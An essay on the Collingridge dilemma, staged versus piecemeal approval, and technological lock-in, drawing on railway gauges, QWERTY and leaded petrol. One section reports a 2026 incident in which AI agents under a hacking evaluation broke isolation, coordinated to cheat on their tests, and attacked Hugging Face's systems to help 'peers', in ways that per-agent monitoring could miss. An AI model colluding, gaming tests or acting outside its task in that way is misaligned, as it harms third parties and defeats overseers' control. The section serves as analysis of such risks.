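# The Collingridge dilemma and the option value of staged decisions

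## What Collingridge argued, and what it means for approving a plan

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in governing technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much has been built around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* and called it the dilemma of control. It has become a standard reference point in technology assessment, the practice of judging a technology's effects on society, if possible before they occur.

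Anyone who has to approve a plan faces a similar difficulty. The reviewer sees the plan while it is still very easy to change, but some of its flaws show only once people have begun to carry it out. An obvious remedy is to do a small part first, look at the result, and then decide about the rest. Economists have studied the benefit of deciding in steps as option value, the extra value of a course of action that leaves later choices open. The remedy does not always work, and Collingridge's argument is the place to start looking for the reason.

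### The argument, premise by premise

Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology. These two conditions rarely hold at the same time. He wrote on page 19 of the book that early on, people cannot know enough about the harm a technology will do to society "to warrant controlling its development". Later they can, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

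Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the drain on oil. By the time he was writing, these problems were obvious but hard to do much about.

He never set the dilemma out as a formal argument, as Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, points out. Croy supplies two reconstructions. One turns on strategies: people can try to predict the consequences, which fails because such predictions are unreliable, or they can react to them, which fails because the developed technology has become rigid. The other turns on the stages of a technology's life. With its unstated steps written in, it runs roughly like this:

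1. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and must be able to change the technology.
2. Early in its life, people can change the technology but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so.
3. Late in its life, people know the effects but can change the technology only slowly and at great cost.
4. Every moment in its life is either early or late in these senses.
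5. So at no moment can people avoid the harm both knowingly and cheaply.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the other three are easier to dispute. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, trace the dilemma to three assumptions behind those premises, about time, knowledge and who has power.

The assumption about time is that a technology moves along a single line from research through development to the market, passing from "early" to "late" on the way. Liebert and Schmidt remark that Collingridge was not very specific about either word. This matters because his conclusion follows only if there is nothing in between. If there is a period when people already know enough and change is still practical, that technology poses no dilemma. Croy thinks that many, perhaps most, technologies are in such a middle state, where people can make reliable predictions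 to some degree. His example is the electric car in 1990. Nobody could predict everything that would follow from it, but people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the petrol car. Whether a technology has a middle period, and how long it lasts, are factual questions to settle case by case.

Collingridge assumed that the relevant knowledge is factual knowledge of a technology's effects, and that it arrives only after the technology has spread. Liebert and Schmidt reply that much research now has a practical purpose from the outset (they call such research "technoscience"), so assessors can examine its aims and potential long before it has any effects. For example, in a companion paper, *Towards a prospective technology assessment* (2010), they note that the implicit goal of fusion research is a huge power station, of more than a gigawatt,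 feeding a centralised grid. People can already debate whether they want such a system, without any forecast.

As the word "warrant" suggests, Collingridge claimed that early observers lack, in words that the companion paper quotes, "sufficient confidence to justify the imposition of disruptive controls", not that they know nothing. Liebert and Schmidt call this statement only partly true. How much confidence is sufficient surely depends on how disruptive the control is. A vague worry in 1908 could not have justified a ban on cars, though it might have justified letting them into a few towns first. Even that mild measure requires some idea of what to look for, and here Collingridge's premise still partly holds, because in 1908, as Croy observes, nobody had the foresight or the means to monitor the air for exhaust.

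The last assumption is about who has power over a technology. Collingridge mostly pictured politicians and officials controlling it from outside. Their control weakens through entrenchment, as other systems, investments, habits and interests come to depend on the technology. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, emphasizes the interests, arguing that by the time the risks are clear, groups have formed that want the technology to continue. On this account, late control faces opposition as well as being expensive. Liebert and Schmidt instead count researchers and engineers, who can change a technology's course from the inside, among the people who shape it.

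### A problem to ease, not a proof of helplessness

Collingridge worked at the Technology Policy Unit of the University of Aston and was active from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. *The Social Control of Technology* was the first of several books, followed by *Critical Decision Making* in 1982, a study of nuclear power in 1983 and *The Management of Scale* in 1992. He liked to study large, expensive projects. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists system-built high-rise housing, nuclear power, big irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. He also wrote about lead, focusing on the experts. In the 1930s the findings of one leading authority, Kehoe, became the basis for an erroneous limit for safe exposure.

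Collingridge took from the philosopher Karl Popper the view that people cannot prove a decision right in advance and should expect to be wrong. From the political scientist Charles Lindblom he took a preference for small changes, which the people affected can contest and adjust as they go. He therefore preferred "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes people can find and put right quickly and cheaply, to relying on better forecasts to escape the dilemma. Nordmann (2010), in *A forensics of wishing*, is otherwise sceptical of attempts to "solve" the dilemma, but he accepts that Collingridge had in mind continuing control that keeps the problem from arising.

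Nordmann thinks it is a conceit to search for a "right moment", a point in the present when people know enough about remote outcomes to design the future. But he also says that societies deal with problems well enough by trying something new, observing what happens, adjusting and observing again, none of which requires claiming to know the future. This is close to the case for deciding in steps.

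Collingridge even said that people should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally. Liebert and Schmidt suspect that if people took his criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies altogether. Genus and Stirling see a tension between this advice and problems such as climate change, which seem to require fast, large-scale change.

Parson thinks experience has refuted the bleakest reading of the dilemma, that control is impossible. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cut their pollution, late but substantially. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the strongest example of his dilemma, but Parson considers it a success of risk management. He puts the projected deaths from the radiation released at Three Mile Island in 1979 at zero. For Chernobyl in 1986, he gives about 35 deaths soon after the accident and about 4,000 projected early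 deaths from cancer, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010 alone.

These figures are good evidence that operators can run a dangerous technology with few deaths. They are weaker evidence against Collingridge, whose complaint was largely that a society cannot change course quickly or cheaply once it has built such technologies. Parson adds an important qualification, that cleaning up afterwards counts as success only if nothing collapses or passes a point of no return while regulators are catching up.

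### From technologies to plans

A family wants to knock its kitchen and dining room into one, and agrees to drawings that look sound. In the third week, the builder opens the wall between the two rooms and finds the waste pipe from the flat upstairs running down the middle of it. When the family agreed to the drawings, it could have kept the wall by erasing a line. Now it has paid for made-to-measure cabinets that fit only the new room, the electrician has wired for the new layout, and the old kitchen is in a skip.

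This example shows every part of the dilemma on a small scale. The flaw became visible only during the work, by which time spending, dependence and irreversible steps had accumulated. A step is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would be about as bad as the harm it did. Smashing the old cabinets was irreversible in this sense, while painting a wall is not. The family also had an option, meaning a choice it was free to take or leave, until it ordered the new cabinets.

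In one respect, though, a plan is easier to deal with than a technology. Cars spread through the separate decisions of many buyers, firms and governments, and nobody could choose the order of events. A plan usually has an author who can reorder its steps and somebody with the authority to stop it. The family could have asked the builder to cut a small hole in the plaster before it ordered anything. The hole would have taken an afternoon and been easy to patch, and it would have exposed the pipe while only the drawings needed changing. The dilemma leaves out this middle period, when people know enough and change is still easy, but a planner can sometimes create it on purpose.

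However, an early test reveals a plan's flaw only sometimes. If the flaw is that the family will hate the smell of frying in its living room, cutting a hole in the plaster won't reveal it. The family will find out only when the whole kitchen is finished and in use.

### Staged approval and piecemeal approval

A gate is a point where a plan stops until someone decides whether it may continue. There are two kinds of plans with gates, which are easy to confuse because both involve repeated approval.

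In staged approval, the reviewer examines the whole plan first, then releases it step by step, with the power to stop it at each gate. The family studies the complete drawings and the full budget, but agrees only to the inspection hole until it has seen what is behind the plaster. At the next gate, it asks whether the whole plan still makes sense given what it found. The family must also be able to stop in practice. If it has already paid the cabinet maker, who will not return the money, a pause to decide about the cabinets is a formality.

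In piecemeal approval, the reviewer judges each step on its own, and nobody judges the plan as a whole. This can happen when a family renovates its kitchen without complete drawings and the builder asks for one decision every Monday. The window frame is rotten, so the family agrees to a new window. Moving the sink is cheapest while the wall is open, so they agree to that too. The old sink leaves a hole in the floor, so the floor needs replacing. Even if each answer is reasonable and the builder deceives no one, after two months the family has paid for an extension it would have refused at the start, and has a kitchen where the oven door hits the table.

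Approval all at once, the ordinary practice of signing off a plan and letting it run, completes the picture.

| Way of approving | Does anyone judge the whole plan beforehand? | Can anyone stop it between steps? |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Yes | No |
| Staged | Yes | Yes |
| Piecemeal | No | Yes, but with only the next step in view |

In staged approval, the reviewer compares each step with a plan that somebody has examined from beginning to end, whereas in piecemeal approval the reviewer compares it only with the situation the previous step left. Both may have the same number of gates in the same places, so a record of signatures won't show which one was used.

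The same choice arises with an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task in a series of actions using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment system. Suppose a shopkeeper uses one to move customer records to a new database. The agent plans to copy the records, check the copy, connect the shop's website to the new database and delete the old one. If the shopkeeper reads the plan first, they can see that only the deletion can't be undone, put a gate before it and run the shop on the new database for a month before going on. Clicking "allow" on each of forty separate commands would give the shopkeeper far more gates, but the deletion would probably come last and look much like the command before it.

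So the number of gates does little to determine whether deciding in steps escapes the dilemma. A gate is useful if the earlier steps have revealed something, if the plan can still be stopped without too much loss, and if the person deciding at the gate can see the larger plan that the step belongs to. Some plans meet all three conditions, but in others the flaw appears only after the last irreversible step, however finely anyone divides them.

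## Why a technology's effects are hard to know early

Whether an early step can reveal a flaw depends on what people don't yet know. An insurer doesn't know whether a particular house will burn down this year, but it knows what a fire would cost and, from past claims, roughly how often fires happen. Decision theorists use the word "risk" for situations like this, in which people can list the possible outcomes and give the odds of each. Collingridge thought that people deciding about a new technology are usually in a worse position, which he called ignorance, in which they can't give the odds of every outcome because nobody can list them all.

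### Why expected value needs a complete list

The standard rule for choosing under risk is to pick the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If one house in a thousand burns down each year and rebuilding costs £200,000, the expected loss is £200 per house per year, and an insurer can charge a little more than that.

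Suppose a town council in 1908 tries the same calculation for motor cars. It lists the possible outcomes, from faster deliveries to frightened horses, and gets a total of plus 40 on some scale of benefit. Smog isn't on the list, so the council has in effect given it a probability of zero. The council could add a line for "something nobody has thought of" and give it a 5 per cent chance, but it must also give that line a value. If the value is minus 100, the total falls to 33 and cars still look good. If it is minus 10,000, the total falls to minus 462. The council has no evidence for either value, so the total depends on a guess.

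This is roughly why Collingridge thought people couldn't maximise expected gain early in a technology's life. But Croy notes that Collingridge used "ignorance" in two senses. In formal decision theory, it means that people can't know all the possible future states of the world. When Collingridge wrote about actual technologies, he meant something weaker, as his word "warrant" suggested: people know too little to justify control. The dilemma of control depends only on this weaker claim, while rejecting expected value altogether seems to require the stronger one.

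Croy also argues that total ignorance wouldn't support Collingridge's own advice. People who knew nothing about the consequences would have no reason to prefer the path that is easiest to correct, and might as well choose at random. Giving something up to be able to correct mistakes makes sense only if they expect mistakes bad enough to justify it, and that is already a prediction. This seems right, but the prediction can be very rough. People who have experience with earlier technologies can expect unpleasant surprises without knowing what they will be.

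Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, would say that the council can always put a number on its doubts. Parson's article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how a few experts worried that collisions in new particle accelerators might set off a process that would destroy the Earth, while others thought this extremely implausible or impossible. Parson thinks that whether one calls that risk extremely small or unknowable depends on how much of a Bayesian one is. Stirling, in *Towards a more convivial politics of science*, complains that the precise-looking language of probabilities hides such difficulties. The council's 5 per cent is open to this complaint because nobody can check the number.

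### Four reasons why knowledge comes late

Some effects of a technology appear only when many people use it. A few cars in a town don't make smog, so a trial with fifty of them would have reassured everybody. Haagen-Smit, working in Los Angeles, did not discover until the 1950s that car exhaust produces photochemical smog. Full-scale use reveals such an effect, but a calculation can too, once somebody understands the mechanism and can multiply one car's exhaust by a million. Waiting without building any cars helps only if scientists find the mechanism in the meantime.

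Other effects need time. Certain chemicals dissolve in fat and build up in animals' bodies, so the harm can appear long after the first exposure. Rachel Carson brought this to public attention in the early 1960s. Some thirty years later, Theo Colborn and her colleagues showed that some of the same chemicals also disrupt hormones, at much lower concentrations. Here a small trial can work, because one contaminated pond may teach as much as a thousand, but somebody has to keep watching it for as long as the harm takes to develop. Putting off the trial doesn't help, because the clock starts with the first exposure. This is learning by doing in a literal sense: the information arrives only if somebody carries out part of the plan. (Economists usually mean something else by the phrase, that producers' costs fall as they gain experience.)

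Some effects depend on how people adapt. When cars use less fuel, each mile costs less and people drive more, which undoes up to a third of the fuel saving. Researchers could measure this in a modest trial by giving a few hundred households efficient cars and checking the mileage after a year. Other adaptations happen only once a technology is common. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) gives the example of the contraceptive pill, which changed norms about premarital sex, family planning and women's work. A trial with a few hundred women could show that the pill prevents pregnancy, but too few women would be taking it for employers and universities to change their expectations.

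Finally, some effects come from many copies of a technology acting together. A navigation program might save one driver ten minutes by sending her down a quiet street. If ten thousand drivers use the same program, it sends them all down that street at rush hour and causes a traffic jam. Each copy reacts to traffic that the other copies helped to create, and they all react the same way, whereas each car adds its share of smog whatever the other cars do. Testing one copy more thoroughly won't reveal the traffic jam. A trial with many copies, on a closed road or in a simulation, might reveal it if there are enough copies and they can affect one another as they would in ordinary use.

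### How Parson's cases test the claim

Collingridge drew mainly on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s. Parson looks at the decades since and asks how well people understood each risk and how much power they had to control it. He finds three types of risk that societies managed fairly well and three that they managed badly.

The largest group of successes involves new technologies that do harm through familiar mechanisms. A new kind of factory still burns fuel, uses materials and leaves waste, and scientists can work out where these go without understanding everything else about the factory. As Parson puts it, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." Regulators were often late in these cases too, but more because of politics than ignorance. Opponents of control argued that a source of pollution was too small to matter or that there was no acceptable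 alternative, and advocates often lost the first round or two. Parson thinks advocates tended to win later because growth, which can make an activity harder to control, also makes it harder to deny that the activity's harm is worth controlling.

His next group of successes includes nuclear power, civil aviation and large electricity grids. Disasters in these systems are rare and have complicated causes, so nobody can calculate the danger reliably. But precaution makes up for some of the missing knowledge, because technically competent organisations run the systems, engineers can add several layers of backup, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle.

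Parson's remaining possible successes involve extreme dangers from scientific research. They are the particle accelerators, the first experiments with recombinant DNA in the early 1970s, and later attempts to make lethal flu viruses spread between mammals. People knew even less about these dangers, but research is comparatively easy to pause because it depends on public money and a small community of scientists. Scientists halted the DNA experiments during the risk assessment, then resumed them under tighter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe followed. The American government was still withholding funds from the flu research when Parson wrote. He admits that the outcomes in the accelerator and DNA cases may be due to luck rather than good management.

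Parson puts first among the failures the risks whose mechanism people discovered only after the product was in wide use. These include smog, acid rain, chemicals that build up in fat, and the destruction of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons. In each case, scientists had honest doubts about a new claim, and companies with money at stake joined the argument. Parson excludes climate change because scientists have known its basic mechanism for more than a century. He concludes that a new mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does.

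Societies also do badly when the harm depends mostly on how people respond to a technology. Parson's examples are smartphones, which affect road safety and teenagers' social lives, and the genetic enhancement of children, which could become a competition between parents. Cheap ways of cooling the climate might similarly weaken the political will to cut emissions.

The last troublesome group consists of broad categories, such as "nanotechnology", "synthetic biology" and "artificial intelligence". Each covers many activities that share only a name and pose different dangers, so people argue about definitions, and rules restrict harmless work but miss dangerous work. Parson mentions that researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning.

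Parson sorted these cases after he knew how they had turned out, and he doesn't claim his types are complete or exclusive, so it is hard to say how well they would predict the next case. The cases are also weaker evidence against Collingridge than the number of successes suggests. People knew enough early on only in the cases with familiar mechanisms. In nuclear power and dangerous research, they imposed strict controls on something they understood poorly. The cases therefore leave much of Collingridge's claim about early knowledge intact, but they undermine the idea that people can't justify control without such knowledge.

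### Attempts to know earlier

Governments have tried to learn a technology's effects in advance through technology assessment and environmental impact assessment. Parson concludes that these have rarely guided decisions as their founders hoped, because they moved on to easier questions or turned into paperwork. He attributes much of this to an imbalance between benefits, which are concrete and immediate and go to particular people, and harms, which are delayed and spread over everyone. Sheila Jasanoff asks whether assessing a technology's consequences is enough, or whether people must also judge its aims. Judging aims doesn't require a forecast, as the fusion example showed, but it wouldn't have predicted smog.

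Researchers in futures studies write scenarios instead. They may organise a Delphi survey, a structured exchange among a panel of experts, or imagine a future and work backwards to the events that could lead to it. Rahwan and colleagues value this work as a source of ideas to test, but point out that it relies on expert intuition and rarely produces measurements. In the council's terms, a scenario can add a possible outcome to the list without giving its probability. Parson would still like official risk assessments to include more of this speculation, with the uncertainties stated, because it leads people to ask how others might want to use a new capability.

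Rahwan and colleagues propose running experiments on technologies that don't exist yet. Their best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash and collected over 40 million decisions. Earlier surveys had found that as citizens, people want such cars to save as many lives as possible, but as customers, they want the cars to protect the passengers. In other experiments, participants take orders from a robot boss while a hidden human makes its decisions.

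Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on imagined technologies can mislead. Participants may not behave as real users would. The technology may also turn out differently than imagined. About twenty years ago, pollsters asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, but nanotechnology developed in other directions. Society may change in the meantime too, as when the Covid-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. Rahwan and colleagues therefore recommend studying technologies that have at least reached the stage of a small prototype, and effects that are moderate and appear quickly. An experiment could test whether people would accept parents choosing an embryo's traits, but it could hardly measure how the stigma attached to the rejected traits would grow over the years.

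Because of these limits, the experiments cannot predict most of the effects that worried Collingridge. They are most useful for adaptations that individuals make soon after they get a technology, and there is little evidence that they predict even these well. Work on driverless cars has informed policy recommendations, but that does not show that its predictions are correct.

### What only many agents together revealed

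In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were running with reduced safeguards, so this wasn't a product in ordinary use. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, studied what the agents had done. Their findings clearly illustrate an effect of many copies acting together.

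OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and organised joint projects to cheat on the test. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of those projects. When the attack began, 533 agents had already been communicating for some hours, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but also referred to helping their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

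An agent on its own has no peers to help and no attack to join, so testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this, however many tests were run. METR also thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a long time to work. It adds that judging how difficult the milestones were would take further experiments, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

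It is less clear whether a small group would have been enough, because METR didn't measure how many agents it takes. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would open a channel to the others. A trial with ten agents would then reveal this about once in a thousand attempts, while a run with 20,000 agents would reveal it about 86 per cent of the time. Once a channel is open, hundreds of agents can use it. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, and the real rate may have been much higher, since agents had set up another message board about five hours before the main one.

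The investigation had other limits. It concentrated on one week in July, the investigators couldn't run the main model, and they relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report says otherwise. Commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version on the forum LessWrong, one reader worried that in future such coordination may not be obvious from any individual transcript. A supervisor who checks agents one at a time could then miss it.

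Running at scale didn't reveal the problem promptly in this case either. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) points out that OpenAI itself dates the first unauthorised channels to May. The company noticed them in mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

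## How a technology becomes hard to change

Finding out about a harm late would matter less if people could still act on it easily, but Collingridge thought that entrenchment usually prevents this. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* compares an entrenched technology to a train on a track, which fairly describes the result of entrenchment but doesn't explain it. Some causes of entrenchment fade as equipment wears out, while others grow stronger with every new user.

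### What builds up around a technology

The simplest cause is that equipment lasts. Suppose an old boiler costs £900 a year to run, and a better one would cost £600 a year to run plus £500 a year to pay off. Anyone buying a first boiler would choose the better model, but the owner of the old one saves £200 a year by keeping it. The money she paid for it is a sunk cost, which she can't recover whatever she does, so only the running cost counts. In *Path Dependence*, a survey of how past choices constrain later ones, Puffert finds this the least interesting kind of persistence because it lasts only as long as the equipment.

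A design choice lasts longer when parts have to fit together. George Stephenson built early railways with the rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had worked with a coal tramway of that gauge. None of the original equipment is still in use, yet more than half of the world's railway routes have his gauge, which many engineers consider too narrow. Track and wheels wear out at different times, so new wheels must fit the existing track and new track must fit the existing wheels. The gauge therefore stays the same even after every part has been replaced. Spain's gauge differs from France's, and the estimated $5 billion cost of converting has deterred Spain from doing so.

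Some technologies also become more useful as more people use them. A railway gained if its trains could run on its neighbours' track, so new lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined. Farmers who want to control pests with predatory insects instead of chemicals face a similar problem. One farmer often can't switch alone, because pesticide drifts over from neighbouring fields and kills the insects. Somebody then has to persuade all the nearby farms to switch together.

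Meanwhile, the alternatives stop improving. Most civilian nuclear reactors have a "light-water" design, which engineers adapted from submarines. According to Puffert's summary, the economist Robin Cowan argued that governments rushed this design into use during the Cold War to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear technology. Engineers then gained so much experience with it that it remained the sensible choice for each new plant, although other designs might have been better with as much development. A country that came to regret its light-water reactors would therefore have no equally mature alternative. It would have to pay for the decades of development that other designs missed, and train engineers in skills that hardly anyone had kept up.

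Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, expects history to be full of such discarded technologies. One of his examples is the steam car, which existed in dozens of versions in 1904. Petrol cars had gained a small lead between 1896 and 1898, and large manufacturers had followed that lead. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam engine could weigh about as much as a conventional car engine and cost no more in fuel. He is rightly cautious about such engineering claims, because nobody has spent nearly as much on steam cars as the industry has on petrol cars.

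People who earn their living from the dominant technology then have good reason to defend it, and they can use the law as well as argument.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that increasing returns alone can lock in one technology, even if everyone chooses sensibly. In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes an immediate and permanent choice. Half of them, whom Arthur calls R-agents, initially prefer A, and the other half, the S-agents, initially prefer B. Each technology improves as more people adopt it.

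Puffert gives a version with numbers. If nA people have already chosen A and nB have chosen B, the next adopter gets these payoffs:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | 10 + 0.1 × nA | 8 + 0.1 × nB |
| S-agent | 8 + 0.1 × nA | 10 + 0.1 × nB |

An S-agent chooses A once 8 + 0.1 × nA exceeds 10 + 0.1 × nB, which happens when A leads by more than 20 adopters. In general, the threshold is the adopter's initial preference divided by the gain from each earlier adopter, here 2 ÷ 0.1. Likewise, R-agents choose B if it leads by more than 20.

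A short run shows what happens at the threshold:

| Adopters of A and B so far | Lead of A | R-agent's payoffs (A, B) | S-agent's payoffs (A, B) | S-agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 10, 8 | 8, 10 | B |
| 55 and 45 | 10 | 15.5, 12.5 | 13.5, 14.5 | B |
| 80 and 60 | 20 | 18, 14 | 16, 16 | Either |
| 81 and 60 | 21 | 18.1, 14 | 16.1, 16 | A |
| 181 and 60 | 121 | 28.1, 14 | 26.1, 16 | A |

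When A leads B by 80 adopters to 60, the outcome is still open. If an S-agent arrives next and chooses B, the lead falls to 19. If an R-agent arrives, the lead rises to 21, and from then on everybody chooses A. Each new adopter then widens the lead and gives the next one a stronger reason to choose A.

A government that wanted to keep B in use could win back the S-agents when adoption stood at 81 to 60 with a subsidy of just over 0.1 each. A hundred adopters later, it would need more than 10.1 for each S-agent and 14.1 for each R-agent. This is why Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do little once a market has settled on one technology. He also saw a problem for governments that want to keep two technologies in use, such as road and rail freight, because a small subsidy won't revive the one that has fallen behind and a large one may drive out the other.

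Until one side passes the threshold, each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* sets out the mathematics. If indifferent adopters stay with their original preference, A's chance of winning from a lead of x is (x + 21) ÷ 42. That is 50 per cent with no lead and about 74 per cent with a lead of 10. From a level start, one technology wins for good after an average of 441 adopters. An observer who knows all the payoffs can be sure that one technology will win, but not which one.

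In this version neither technology is better for everybody, so the result is bad only for the people who preferred the losing one. Arthur also considered a case with a clear loss. Suppose all adopters have the same tastes, and the payoff is 10 + 0.1 × nA from choosing A and 4 + 0.3 × nB from choosing B. The first adopter chooses A, because 10 is more than 4, and so does everyone afterwards, because B never gets its first user. If the first hundred adopters had all chosen B, their total payoff would have been 1,885 instead of 1,495.

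These results depend on returns that keep growing. If both technologies stop improving early enough, they can share the market. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads because engineers run out of good sites for dams, and Arthur expected technologies with rising costs to share the market too.

### The dispute over lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the theory and its most famous example. Their theoretical objection, as Puffert reports it, is that people can look ahead. In the last example, a firm that owned B could sell it below cost at first. To match A, it would have to give the first adopter a subsidy of 6, the next one 5.7, and so on until 20 people had B and it could compete without a subsidy. The subsidies total 63, far less than the 390 that the first hundred adopters would gain, so the firm could recover the money by raising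 the price later. Arthur had assumed that nobody owned either technology.

Puffert replies that the firm would have to know B's payoffs in advance, and people usually don't know the payoffs of a new product. Paul David, who developed the theory alongside Arthur, had already pointed out that a market may settle on one technology before anybody knows what the others would have been worth. This is very close to Collingridge's dilemma, and the example shows how the control cost, the cost of remedying a mistaken decision, can grow. If people discover B's promise only after a hundred have adopted A, the cost of getting B started rises from 63 to about 435, because A has improved in the meantime and B hasn't.

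The QWERTY keyboard is the famous example. David argued in 1985 that it became the standard largely because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave more people a reason to learn QWERTY. The Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s did much better in some experiments but never caught on.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. They showed that the experiments David relied on were dubious, and cited others that put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, point out that August Dvorak himself wrote the 1944 US Navy study that strongly favoured his keyboard. A government test with 20 typists, published in 1956, found no justification for switching.

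Galbraith and Kay also deny that QWERTY was an accident. On the first typewriters, the metal bars that carried the letters tended to jam if the typist used two neighbouring ones in quick succession. Typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would use neighbouring bars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout.

The critics have largely won the argument about the keyboard's quality. Puffert accepts that retraining typists wouldn't pay, though he cites an expert's estimate that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives. He also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's point about typing schools. Galbraith and Kay doubt that QWERTY's history keeps it in use, because it remains dominant even though anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard with a simple program. Their argument seems to overlook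 the remaining difficulties of switching, since people still have to relearn how to type and will struggle whenever they use somebody else's computer. When the gain is only a few per cent, it is hard to tell whether these difficulties prevent people from switching or they just have little reason to switch.

Britain's coal wagons are better evidence. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them in 1915 as "silly little bobtailed carriages". They were small, had antiquated brakes and belonged to many different owners, including the collieries. According to research by Scott that Puffert describes, modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the law obliged railways to carry the old wagons at set rates or pay their owners high compensation, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The old wagons survived until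 the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries after the Second World War, and the problem was then soon fixed. The historian Van Vleck had defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited from such deliveries.

Liebowitz and Margolis would call such an outcome inefficient only if improving it would have cost less than the improvement was worth, including the cost of getting everybody to agree. Scott didn't work out what changing the law would have cost, so the wagons may not count as inefficient by this test. The test is a reasonable way to judge whether a market has failed, but it doesn't address Collingridge's worry that a technology can become too expensive to replace.

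### Forecasts, rivals and experts

Collingridge also described how planners keep choosing an established technology because their own forecasts seem to require it. He called this the hedging circle, and his main example was electricity. Genus and Stirling explain that planners forecast demand generously because they fear supplying too little.

Suppose consumers use 100 units of electricity now and would use 110 in ten years, but the planners predict 130 and build power stations to match. The utility has surplus electricity and sells it cheaply, so builders fit electric heating in new houses and demand climbs to 128. The forecast now looks accurate, so the planners use the same method for the next ten years.

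The planners define a mistake as failing to meet the predicted demand. By that standard, insulating houses looks riskier than building another large power station, because it would leave a shortage if demand did reach 130. They can't find their error by watching demand, because their own plan raised it and made the forecast seem right. They would have to look at a similar region that built less. Collingridge preferred systems made of many small units, which planners can add as demand appears, though he recognised that this gives up some economies of scale.

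Collingridge thought that competition often reinforces the circle, because once rival firms or countries all believe that a technology is the future, they compete to build the best version of it and stop looking for alternatives. The contest between VHS and Betamax video recorders gives this some support. Puffert cites evidence that suppliers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others backing it and concluded that it would win.

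Collingridge also worried about dogmatism among experts. Large organisations and governments commission much of the expert work on a technology, and he thought this made experts too optimistic and too narrowly technical. Secrecy rules can shield important claims from criticism, and critics usually have less money to pay for expertise. He saw nothing wrong with scientists arguing for a side, as long as they kept to scientific standards.

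Collingridge also thought that learning by trial and error requires different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. That may be good advice for a new project but is doubtful for an entrenched technology. The legal rights of Britain's wagon owners came close to a veto and helped keep a bad system running.

### How lead left petrol

The coal wagons disappeared after the state had taken over two industries, but leaded petrol, which also worried Collingridge, disappeared without such a drastic step. American drivers first bought it in 1923. Lead kept engines from "knocking", a kind of uneven burning, so manufacturers could build more powerful engines, which in turn needed leaded fuel. Public health experts warned of the danger at a government conference in 1925, but by the early 1970s nearly all American petrol contained lead.

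The change came from the catalytic converter, which manufacturers began fitting to most American cars in the 1975 model year to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. Lead ruins a converter, so the Environmental Protection Agency required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974. People with older cars could still buy leaded petrol, but the new cars had filler necks too narrow for the nozzle of a leaded pump.

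As the old cars wore out, sales of leaded petrol fell. The agency then cut the permitted amount of lead from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986, and it let refineries that reduced lead early sell their unused allowances to slower ones. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1 January 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

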